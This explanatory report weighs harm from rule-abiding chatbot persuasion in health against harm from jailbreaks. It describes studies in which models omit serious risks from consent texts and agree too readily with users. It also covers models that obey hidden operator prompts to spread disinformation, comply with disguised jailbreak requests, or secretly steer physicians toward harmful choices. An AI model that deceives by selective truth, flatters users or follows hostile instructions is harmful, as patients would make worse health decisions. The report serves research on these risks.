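# Persuasion by AI in Health Communication: Why People May Not Notice or Resist It, and What Could Protect Them

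## Persuasion, manipulation and jailbreaks in health conversations

AI persuasion in health is the influence of machine-written text on what people believe and do about their health, including whether they take a drug, accept a vaccine, join a trial or see a doctor. It happens mostly in conversations with chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which use large language models, systems that learn to write from vast amounts of text. This influence can be helpful, as when a chatbot corrects a myth about vaccines, but it can also be harmful. A better-known danger is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model break its own safety rules. A newer question is whether persuasion that breaks no rule could do more damage in health than jailbreaks do.

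Suppose a woman of 58 has been prescribed a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, and plans to start it on Monday. She tells a chatbot that she dislikes taking pills and asks what she should know first. It gives a friendly, correct answer: some people on statins report muscle pain, the drugs slightly raise the risk of type 2 diabetes, diet and exercise also lower cholesterol, and many people who take a statin for years would never have had a heart attack anyway. She asks whether she could reasonably try diet first. The chatbot says many people do and offers her a meal plan. On Monday she doesn't start the statin. Everything the chatbot said was true, and there was no obvious reason for safety training to block any of it. But the chatbot never mentioned that statins reduce heart attacks and strokes, which is why her doctor prescribed one.

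Two lawsuits against OpenAI concern real conversations with much worse outcomes. In October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, sued in California. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering the anti-seizure medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. According to the complaint, as reported in EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), she cut her daily lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero. No court has yet tested the claim that the taper contributed to her death. If the allegations are true, ChatGPT gave her the means to stop the drug, but whether it also persuaded her depends on whether the conversation led her to that decision or she had already made it.

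The other plaintiff is Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening blood clot in the lung, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). OpenAI says the chatbot does not replace medical professionals. According to *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI* (Small, 2026), the chatbot at first recommended a doctor, then stopped, and assured Winters that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail." This sentence is an example of tailoring, which means fitting a message to a recipient's group, personality, or the reasons they have just given.

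### How many people ask

In January, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) put the number of people worldwide who ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week at over 230 million. By July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put it at more than 300 million. These are the company's own counts, and they include people who want a healthier routine as well as people deciding about a drug.

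A Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026 gives a better idea of what people want to know (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). Thirty-four per cent use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. Of all adults, a quarter use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments, 18% to ask about things they feel uncomfortable discussing, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor, the decision at issue in Winters's suit. Use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over, so the age group with the most prescriptions is for now the least exposed.

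Of these users, 47% call the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not very or not at all helpful. These ratings measure satisfaction, and the woman with the statin would probably have chosen "very helpful" too.

EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI* reports that 84% of US consumers who use AI for health information use ChatGPT and 49% use Gemini, so a small change in how ChatGPT frames its answers would reach most of them. The user is not always the patient. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 Americans sent ChatGPT more than 40 million messages a week about someone else's healthcare, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026), so an answer that persuades a caregiver may change which medicines the patient takes.

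### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Some scholars count threats as persuasion, while others limit the term to honest argument. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, take a position in between in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They define persuasion as any influence on a belief or action that the person could at least in theory resist, so the term covers both fair and unfair means.

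Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence and leaves the person free to judge them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning. El-Sayed and colleagues count a model's text as manipulative if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. It must do so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information. It must also be likely to degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of the person's decision.

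The bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby separates influence that bypasses reason from influence that counters it. The first works outside awareness, while the second stirs up a fear or desire that the person feels but that conflicts with their considered judgement. A chatbot's friendly tone can plausibly bypass reason, because it can make a claim more credible without being evidence for it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar gave 477 people wrong answers from a supposed AI health assistant and varied how conversational it was. People found the chattier version more credible, even when a false claim was as crude as ginger working better than chemotherapy against cancer.

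Whether anyone manipulated those readers depends on whether manipulation requires intent. One standard definition, which El-Sayed and colleagues quote from the work of Daniel Susser and others, speaks of "intentionally and covertly" influencing a decision. That definition fits people better than software, and El-Sayed and colleagues' own 2024 test for model outputs leaves out intention and considers the text's likely effect on its reader. A follow-up study from Google DeepMind, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), brings intention back by describing manipulation as deliberately circumventing someone's capacity to reason. The difference doesn't affect their experiments, because the researchers wrote the goal into the model's instructions, but it matters outside the laboratory. Nobody wanted the woman with the statin to skip her pills,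 so she wasn't manipulated if manipulation requires intent, yet the lopsided answer could still meet all three conditions of the 2024 test. For health, the output-based test looks more useful, since a missed drug does the same damage whether or not anyone meant it. Its drawback is that somebody has to predict how readers will react before calling a text manipulative.

Deception is manipulation that creates a false belief. A speaker can deceive people with true statements by choosing and emphasizing them in a way that misleads. This is selective truth, also called paltering in the research literature. A speaker can also manipulate people without deceiving them, for example by exploiting their guilt.

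Suppose a nurse wants a hesitant father to have his daughter vaccinated against measles. She gives him her best arguments, tells him about fever and the rarer side effects, answers his questions and accepts his decision. She is openly trying to change his mind, and this is rational persuasion. She might also tell him about a child she once saw in intensive care. The story frightens him, but the risk is real, and El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good deliberation can include relevant emotion. She would be manipulating him, however good her cause, if she let him think that most unvaccinated children end up in intensive care.

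Her clinic could also book every child an appointment and let parents cancel. This is nudging, which Akbulut and colleagues define as altering the "choice architecture", the way options are presented. Threatening to remove her family from the clinic's patient list would be coercion, which narrows the options by force or threat. Chatbots can rarely coerce anyone, but they can argue, and they can nudge through what they list first or suggest by default.

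People mix persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body. These labels therefore fit particular statements better than they fit the speaker as a whole, whether the speaker is a coach or a chatbot.

### Harm from the process, harm from the outcome

The nurse who exaggerated helped the child but still wronged the father. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to deliberate, and by their definition all manipulation causes it. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation works and the resulting belief or behaviour is against the person's own interests.

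An unfair process and a bad outcome can each occur without the other. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who is persuaded by good arguments to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The process was fair, but the outcome was bad. In the nurse's case, the process was unfair but the outcome was good. Philosophers describe manipulation as a *pro tanto* wrong, one that always counts against an act but that other considerations can outweigh. A defender of the nurse would say that protection from measles outweighs it. A critic could reply that the father may one day find out and then doubt her about everything else.

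Each kind of harm needs its own measurement. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, which researchers can count in transcripts before a product goes on sale. Efficacy is how much the model's persuasion changes people, which researchers can measure only in experiments with people. Akbulut and colleagues measured both in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India, and found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. Their efficacy measure counts every change in belief or behaviour, even those caused by good arguments, so a large change does not prove manipulation. It does not prove harm either, because ethics rules forbid researchers to injure participants, and experiments therefore use small stakes in place of serious ones.

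Detection means that the recipient notices that a machine wrote a text, that the text is meant to persuade, or that it is false. Someone can notice one of these and miss the others. Resistance means keeping one's belief or choice when the argument gives no good reason to change it, so a father who changes his mind about measles because of good evidence has not failed to resist.

### Who controls what

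Up to three parties shape a chatbot's answer. The developer trains the model, including safety training that teaches it to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a poison. The operator builds a product on the model, such as a pharmacy's app or an insurer's helpline. The operator also writes the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives with every conversation and that the user normally does not see. The user types the questions. With ChatGPT, OpenAI is both developer and operator.

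A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training is meant to make it refuse. It typically comes from the user, who might ask the model to play a character without rules. This user knows the model is being manipulated and wants the result. An operator who wants one-sided answers about a product can simply use the system prompt to set the tone, name the products to recommend and list the subjects to avoid. The model will refuse such instructions only where the developer has trained it to refuse operators too, and the person talking to it sees a normal conversation.

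Akbulut and colleagues tested two chatbot conditions, both using Gemini 3 Pro, that differed only in the system prompt. Both prompts gave the model a hidden goal. One told it to use specific manipulative tactics, and the other told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. An obvious way for a model to promote one option without saying anything false is to select which true facts it mentions.

Users also have some control. When OpenAI introduced its health feature in January 2026, it let users add custom instructions to steer the chatbot away from sensitive topics or change how it framed its answers. For example, someone who doesn't want to hear about side effects can tell the chatbot not to mention them.

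### When every sentence is true

Suppose a shop that sells herbal remedies runs a chatbot, and a customer who takes the contraceptive pill asks whether St John's wort would help her low mood. The chatbot replies that trials have found it can relieve mild depression better than a placebo, that people have used it for centuries, and that it tends to cause fewer side effects than standard antidepressants. All of this is accurate, but the chatbot doesn't mention that St John's wort can make the pill fail.

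She asked whether the product would help *her*, and she had mentioned the pill. If she had asked only what the benefits were, a list of them would have been incomplete, but calling it manipulation would be a stretch. The omission also differs from the missing allergy because the model had the relevant information this time. If the shop instructed the model in its system prompt to promote the product and avoid discussing interactions, the answer also has an intention behind it and counts as manipulation under every definition above. If the model merely happened to answer that way, the answer counts as manipulation under the output-based test but not under the definitions that require intention.

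Medicine, unlike most other fields, has a standard for judging omissions. *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine* (Allen, Earp and Wilkinson, 2025) describes health professionals' duty to inform patients about benefits, risks and alternatives, which UK courts established in cases such as *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). The statin answer covered the risks and alternatives but left out the benefit, while the herbal shop's answer gave the benefits but left out the risk that mattered. A clinician who gave either answer would have failed in this duty without saying anything false.

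A 2026 case study by Rudra and colleagues in *Research Ethics* tested this on consent texts, whose purpose is disclosure. The researchers had ChatGPT-5 write three texts for a first-in-human phase I cancer trial, in which doctors give a new drug to people for the first time, mainly to learn whether it is safe and at what dose. They gave it a standard instruction for the first text, told it to be strictly neutral in the second, and told it to nudge the reader subtly towards enrolling in the third. They then compared how the texts dealt with voluntariness, risks and discomforts, possible benefits, and scientific and social value.

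The nudging text emphasized intensive monitoring, reversibility and the value of contributing to science, according to *New paper* (2026), a summary from TU Braunschweig, where several of the researchers work. It left out serious risks that both other texts disclosed, including bleeding and QT prolongation, a disturbance of the heart's electrical rhythm that can become fatal. The summary says this was done "without changing a single fact".

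Such a text meets the test for manipulation and, on the belief-based definition, the test for deception as well. One could reasonably object that every text leaves things out, so omission alone cannot make a text manipulative. But this omission differs from ordinary selection. Almost anyone would want to know about bleeding before agreeing to an untested drug. A consent form also implies that it includes the serious risks, so a reader who finds none will falsely conclude that there are none, even though every sentence is true. The stress on reversibility encourages the same conclusion. Lack of space or knowledge cannot explain the omission, because the same model disclosed the same risks under the other two instructions.

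The researchers' word for this, "nudging", is therefore too mild. Akbulut and colleagues use "nudge" to mean rearranging the options while leaving the chooser able to see them. Putting the paragraph on monitoring first would be a nudge, but deleting the mention of bleeding changes what the patient thinks the option is. The evidence is limited to three texts, one trial and one model. It shows that a single line of instruction can produce a misleading consent form, but not how many more patients would sign.

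### How studies measure a change of mind

Such estimates come in four main units, which are easy to confuse. In many experiments, people rate a belief from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and the result is reported as the average shift in *points*, usually compared with a control group that had no such conversation. An average of 5 points can mean that everyone moved by 5, or that one person in ten moved by 50 and the rest did not move. *Percentage points* compare shares of people. If 40% of one group and 46% of another intend to have a vaccine, the difference is 6 percentage points, or a relative increase of 15%. An *odds ratio* compares odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, or p/(1 − p). An odds ratio of 2 raises a 1% chance to about 2% but a 50% chance only to about 67%, so "twice the odds" means "twice as likely" only for rare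 events. A *standardised effect size*, often Cohen's *d*, divides the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If answers on the belief scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, a shift of 5 points gives a *d* of 0.2, which is small by convention. If the answers follow the usual bell-shaped spread, about 58% of the persuaded group would then score above the control group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

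## The argument that persuasion is the larger risk

Nobody seems to have published the whole case for ranking persuasion above jailbreaks in health, but several research groups have published parts of it. Put together, their work gives four premises and a conclusion:

1. Persuasion needs no attacker and no broken rule.
2. It changes what people believe and choose about their health.
3. People often fail to notice it, and often fail to resist it when they do notice.
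4. Safeguards that screen single answers for forbidden content let it through.
5. So persuasion may do more harm in total than jailbreaks do.

The premises make the conclusion plausible but do not prove it, because a danger can be common, unnoticed and unscreened and still be small.

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to making the whole argument. It argues that AI safety in medicine has focused on "discrete flaws" such as invented facts and bias, and that conversation is a separate hazard because a model can steer the judgement it should support. It doesn't compare this hazard with jailbreaks. The step from single conversations to total harm comes from the University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?*, which is about persuasion in general. It suggests that the main risk may lie in scale, speed and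 coordination rather than in the force of individual messages.

### Evidence for the premises

Several studies found that chatbots gave slanted or misleading answers even when no one had attacked the model. Researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada asked six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, conditions linked to stem cell treatment. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers, according to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026). A clinic could presumably reach patients this way with a good website, without hacking the model.

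Advertisers can also sway a chatbot's treatment advice without breaking a rule. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. The test did not measure how many patients would have followed the advice.

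An answer can mislead even when no clinic or advertiser is involved. Monica Agrawal's team at Duke University School of Medicine collected 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots and drew attention to a type of answer that, like the statin answer, is technically correct but medically inappropriate because it lacks context.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of ordinary use. Two of its authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, after filtering out those in which the user showed malicious intent. A model rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied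 fabricated information. In health and wellness, about 5% of conversations had moderate or severe potential of some kind. Claude mostly created this potential by agreeing too readily with what users already believed, and less often by inventing facts.

Sharma and colleagues found that only 0.048% of all conversations showed signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief. They think the true figure is higher, since people who act on bad advice rarely come back to tell the chatbot.

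Evidence for the second premise, that AI changes health beliefs and choices, has to come from experiments with people, such as those by Akbulut and colleagues. The premise must cover choices as well as beliefs, because a patient who comes to doubt statins but still takes them is not harmed.

On the third premise, Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. People may like being agreed with, or they may sincerely want someone else to decide. Either way, a company that relies on user ratings to find problems would see these conversations as better than average.

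The fourth premise is that safety tests can miss persuasion. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the industry consortium MLCommons tests whether models withstand jailbreaks. Its eleven hazard categories include violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, hate and self-harm, but not persuasion or medical advice. Each test consists of one prompt and one response. The statin answer and the consent text that left out the bleeding would both pass.

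Filters can catch false claims more easily than selectively presented facts. Hussain, Zhao and Vincent (2025), in *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs*, examined 109 attacks on three models and concluded that language models can effectively detect health misinformation written by either models or people. But Nan (2026) points out in *Generative AI and health misinformation* that many misleading health claims are partly true or out of context, and the true part can keep an automated checker from detecting the misleading conclusion. Better fact-checking would therefore reduce the harm from jailbreaks more than the harm from selectively presented facts.

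Short tests also miss harm that builds up slowly. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argues this about mental health, where a person's beliefs can drift over hundreds of exchanges without a single overtly unsafe message. Many tests grade only one reply, and newer ones often stop after five turns. As Winters describes his conversations, ChatGPT recommended a doctor at first, so a test of its early answers would have found good advice. Companies have begun to run longer tests. Morrin cites a 40-turn test by OpenAI and one by Anthropic that apparently ran for 15 turns, both on suicide and self-harm. The fourth premise therefore describes a common practice that developers can change.

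Refusal rates can also be a misleading measure of a model's safety. In *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had eight models try to persuade a simulated person on topics such as scams and misinformation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the unethical tasks, more than any other model, but used unethical tactics heavily in the tasks it accepted. These were simulations with models that are now old, and health was not the focus. Still, the results suggest that a developer who counts only refusals could misjudge which model is safest.

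### What misuse can already do in health

The argument that jailbreaks are the larger risk starts with how easily people have made chatbots produce health disinformation, meaning false claims made deliberately to mislead. In March 2024, Bradley Menz and colleagues published a test of assistants from five companies in *The BMJ*. They asked for articles claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer or that an alkaline diet cures cancer. According to BMJ Group's *Many publicly accessible AI assistants lack adequate safeguards*, ChatGPT, Google's Bard and an assistant running Meta's Llama 2 refused only 7 of 150 requests, while Claude 2 refused all of them. The researchers reported the problem to the developers and tried again twelve weeks later. Nothing had improved, and Microsoft's Copilot now complied with requests it had first refused.

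A chatbot can mislead the people who come to it with questions, whereas an article first has to reach readers. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) used the channel for operators' system prompts to give five models hidden instructions to answer health questions falsely but convincingly. They asked each model ten questions twice, and 88 of the 100 answers contained disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta gave disinformation in every answer, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of 20. The answers included false claims that HIV is airborne and that garlic can replace antibiotics.

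This 88% measures how often the models obeyed a hostile operator, so a patient who opens the ordinary ChatGPT app does not face an 88% chance of a false answer. Ashley Hopkins, the senior researcher, stressed that the result does not reflect how the models normally behave, according to Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025).

The same group tested consumer chatbots again in November 2025. Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, sent each of six chatbots 90 requests for disinformation, 30 direct and 60 disguised. ChatGPT and Claude produced no disinformation. Gemini refused every direct request but complied with 58 of the 60 disguised ones. Copilot, Grok and Meta AI each complied with between 47% and 63% of direct requests and, together,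 with about three quarters of disguised ones.

ChatGPT complied with none of the requests and Copilot with two thirds, although they ran closely related OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5. A user's protection probably depends on the product as well as the model. ChatGPT's improvement since 2023 also shows that developers can block this kind of misuse, which slightly supports the argument that persuasion is the larger risk. If the most popular chatbot blocks such requests, the remaining harm in its health conversations will come mostly from answers that break no rule.

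Results for other systems are worse. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* found that two DeepSeek models produced nearly all the medical disinformation that researchers requested, and that GPT-4o, accessed through Copilot, produced it in 35 of 50 cases. A third party can also misuse a model by tampering with someone else's conversation. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* found that such tampering led commercial models to give unsafe treatment advice in 102 of 108 simulated dialogues, including recommending drugs that are dangerous in pregnancy.

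All these studies count texts. In their review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) separate the production of false content from its spread, its credibility, changes in behaviour and clinical harm. Evidence for one stage doesn't carry over to the next, and they found very little evidence linking AI-generated misinformation to lasting changes in behaviour or to injured patients. A sceptic about persuasion can fairly ask how many patients slanted answers have hurt, but we have no better evidence on how many jailbreaks have hurt.

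### A formula for the comparison

A simple formula shows what each side would have to prove:

harm = people reached × change in the chance of a bad choice × harm of that choice

In symbols, this is H = N × Δp × h, where Δp is the chance of a bad choice with the AI's influence minus the chance without it. Someone who would have skipped the statin anyway adds nothing to the total, however misleading the chatbot was.

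Sharma and colleagues did the first part of such a calculation. They assumed a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and multiplied that by their rate of 0.076%, which gives about 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. This figure estimates how often the danger arises across all topics, but not how many people then make bad choices or how much those choices harm them.

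The numbers in the following table are invented and show only how the formula behaves. The unit of harm is a year of healthy life lost.

| Hypothetical case | People reached in a year | Change in the chance of a bad choice | Healthy years lost per bad choice | Total healthy years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted but rule-abiding answers | 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Health disinformation from jailbroken models | 50,000 | 1 in 50 | 2 | 2,000 |
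| Slanted answers with a tenth of the effect | 10,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Jailbreaks that help would-be mass killers | 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 30,000,000 | 3,000 |

In the first two rows, a jailbreak is twenty times as likely as persuasion to change a given person's choice, and the changed choice does four times as much damage. Persuasion still does more harm in total because it reaches two hundred times as many people. This comparison is the core of the argument that persuasion is the larger risk, and it depends on slanted answers changing 1 choice in 1,000. If they change fewer than 1 in 2,500, jailbreaks do more total harm.

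The best evidence that the effect could be that small comes from politics, not health. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot they had built for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against one group's views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. That group's attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's attitudes by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the first group shifted by 1 percentage point, which could have been chance, and the second by 21.

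The stealthy chatbot rarely had an opportunity to persuade. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged economic conversations, 40% of the people in that group never had a conversation in which basic income came up. Most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to discuss a chosen topic, so they measure the effect of a conversation that might never happen otherwise. If the real effect is a tenth of the assumed one, as in the third row of the table, slanted answers lead to a loss of 500 healthy years, a quarter of the loss from the jailbreaks in the second row.

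This objection is serious, but it is weaker in health than in politics, because few people ask a chatbot about basic income, whereas people who ask about a drug have raised the subject themselves. A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to that situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which described it more favourably to some than to others. Attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. That is roughly half the effect of the openly persuasive conversation, although the topics and instructions differed. Halving the effect in the first row would leave 2,500 healthy years lost, still slightly more than from the jailbreaks. A tenfold cut seems right for a company that promotes its supplement in chats about holidays, but too large for a chatbot that gives a one-sided answer to a question about statins.

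Persuasion also does good, which is easy to miss in the formula. When a chatbot talks someone out of a vaccine myth, that person becomes less likely to make a bad choice, so Δp is negative. If another 10 million people each became 1 in 1,000 less likely to make an equally harmful choice, the net harm of AI persuasion would be zero. The net figure is the right one for deciding whether people should use chatbots for health at all. But the 5,000 lost years still count when deciding where to add safeguards, because the people who lost them gain nothing from someone else's vaccination. Jailbreaks have no comparable benefits to offset their harm.

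### Rare catastrophes

The most obvious objection is that some jailbreaks could help someone kill on a huge scale. The last row of the table covers a hypothetical case in which 100 people a year use a jailbroken model to try to cause an epidemic. The jailbreak raises each person's chance of success by one in a million, and a success would kill a million people who each had 30 healthy years left. That adds 3,000 lost years on average. With the 2,000 from disinformation, the total for jailbreaks equals the 5,000 from persuasion, and a slightly larger increase in the chance of success would make it higher.

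Nobody knows the true chance. Maple and colleagues tested eight models whose weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, are public. Even with plain requests, 11.08% of answers were unsafe. Jailbreaks raised the share to 18.65%, with the largest increases in indiscriminate weapons and violent crimes. However, an answer can violate the benchmark's standard without being good enough to help someone build anything.

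One reply is that the argument was always about health communication, which does not include recipes for pathogens. With that limit the argument survives, but its claim is more modest. A health service or the maker of a medical chatbot can use it to decide what to worry about, but it does not justify a developer moving staff from weapons safeguards to persuasion. That decision depends on a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous harm, and the result could favor either choice. Developers may not have to choose, though, because they can train the same model to refuse help with weapons and to mention the benefits of statins.

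### When a misused model does the persuading

Some harms fall under both risks. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to persuade a simulated person of 600 statements, ranging from harmless facts to calls for violence. Jailbreaking made models attempt persuasion more often, but many often did so without it. Such attempts can cause harm. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that models with standard guardrails and permission to lie raised real people's belief in conspiracy theories.

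Barrit and colleagues gave 225 physicians an AI assistant for cases in neurocritical care, their own field. When the researchers had secretly told the assistant to steer the physicians towards harmful options, 49% of the physicians' decisions were harmful, compared with 2% when they had told it to steer them towards correct ones. Most of the physicians who made harmful decisions reported nothing unusual about the assistant.

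The physicians' bad decisions began with a hostile instruction and were completed by persuasion, so counting them as both misuse and persuasion would inflate both totals. One workable rule is to classify a harm by the defence that would have prevented it. The harm counts as misuse if the model should have refused the instruction and didn't, and as persuasion if there was nothing to refuse. By this rule the physicians' decisions count as misuse, so the most dramatic number no longer supports the argument that persuasion is the larger risk. The remaining evidence comes from ordinary conversations, which so many people have that small effects may add up.

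The experiment still gives the argument some support, because expertise and the power to decide did not protect physicians from a persuasive model. If physicians could not resist, patients probably cannot rely on their own judgement either, whatever the reason for a model's slant. But the model in this experiment pursued a harmful goal through a series of decisions, and an ordinary chatbot that leaves out a benefit is much less persistent.

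### Models without safeguards

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, which can weaken or remove its safety training. Medical models are vulnerable to such training and to hostile prompts, according to *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*. Cyprus Mail reported that some developers advertise "uncensored" models. Someone who uses one doesn't need a jailbreak, so jailbreak rates for ChatGPT understate what a determined person can do. Small models are vulnerable to attack even before anyone alters them. The three that Maple and colleagues tested, with 31 billion parameters or fewer, gave unsafe answers about 21 percentage points more often under attack, although three models are too few to establish this for small models in general.

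The usual reply is that hardly anyone asks a model with its safeguards removed about their health, so such models have a low N in the formula. Most Americans who use AI for health use ChatGPT, and people who download a model without safeguards generally know that it has none.

This reply holds for what people read in a chatbot, but not for text posted elsewhere. Baydili and colleagues describe an earlier study by Menz and colleagues in which a public language model produced 102 disinformation articles about vaccines and e-cigarettes in 65 minutes. Readers on social media would not know or care which model wrote them. Some open-weight models also reach many people directly. Numerous Chinese hospitals have built DeepSeek into their clinical work, according to *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*. Open-weight models therefore make the risk of misuse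 larger than tests of the big consumer chatbots suggest, though nobody has measured by how much.

### The hostile operator

An operator who writes a one-sided system prompt does not fit neatly on either side of the comparison, because no user has jailbroken the chatbot but someone with a motive is still interfering with its answers. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, including one about sinus treatments. They use the episode to illustrate the fear that a company could steer what millions of its users believe.

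Either side could win this argument by choosing its definitions. If every operator's instruction counts as persuasion, the 88 false answers that Modi and colleagues obtained become evidence that persuasion is the larger risk, but if every such instruction counts as an attack, so does the herbal shop's instruction to its chatbot not to discuss interactions. The rule about defences divides the cases more fairly. A model can refuse an order to say that HIV is airborne, and a filter can catch the sentence if the model doesn't refuse, so that case belongs with jailbreaks. The herbal shop's case belongs with persuasion, because its chatbot said nothing false about St John's wort and a rule against false or forbidden content would have allowed both the instruction and the answer. This classification requires reading "no attacker" in the first premise as "no attacker who breaks a rule".

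Operators of health chatbots also have an advantage that Grok's owner lacked. Users easily notice when a chatbot raises a subject they didn't ask about, and they may stop using it. The stealthy chatbot in the politics experiment avoided this by waiting for an opening, which is why it persuaded so few people. A pharmacy's or supplement seller's chatbot doesn't have to wait, because customers come to it with questions about the seller's products.

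## Influence on patients when no safeguard is broken

A chatbot can give patients slanted advice even when nobody has attacked it and it works as its developer intended. The slant may come from how the developer trained the chatbot, the operator's instructions, an advertisement, or how the patient words the question. The strongest evidence concerns training and comes from a working hospital.

### A chatbot before the doctor's appointment

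*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a month-long experiment that began in June 2025 at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. Outpatients there go straight to a specialist and get about nine minutes with them, so they have little time to ask questions.

During the experiment, 179 of the hospital's physicians saw outpatients. The researchers randomly assigned 117 of them to a group in which some patients would get a health chatbot, and the other 62 to a group in which no patient would. They then sent a link to the chatbot to a random half of the patients who booked online with the 117 physicians, on average about a day before the visit. This produced 5,828 visits with access and 5,838 without, all to the same physicians, so differences between physicians cannot explain the results. The researchers also used 6,010 visits to the other 62 physicians as a comparison,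 and found that meeting chatbot users had not changed how physicians treated their other patients.

Patients used the chatbot before 17% of the visits for which they had a link. It reminded them throughout that it did not replace a physician. Two thirds of their messages described symptoms and asked for a cause. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label what the chatbot said about tests and medicines in 1,192 exchanges:

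| Topic | Patients' messages that raise it | Chatbot's replies that raise it | Chatbot's mentions that recommend it without any caution | Chatbot's mentions with a caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 8.5% | 58.2% | 94.5% | 3.3% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 0.8% | 11.0% | 3.8% | 90.8% |
| Antibiotics | 0.1% | 18.2% | 7.8% | 87.6% |
| Other medicines | 11.4% | 58.9% | 19.1% | 69.7% |

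The chatbot usually brought up these subjects itself, and its replies tended to caution against medicines but not against tests. Some of this difference comes from the labelling rules, which counted a list of tests and their purposes as a recommendation. They also counted a reply that antibiotics would not cure a patient's toothache as a caution, although it was sound advice. The labels therefore measure the direction of the chatbot's advice but not its accuracy.

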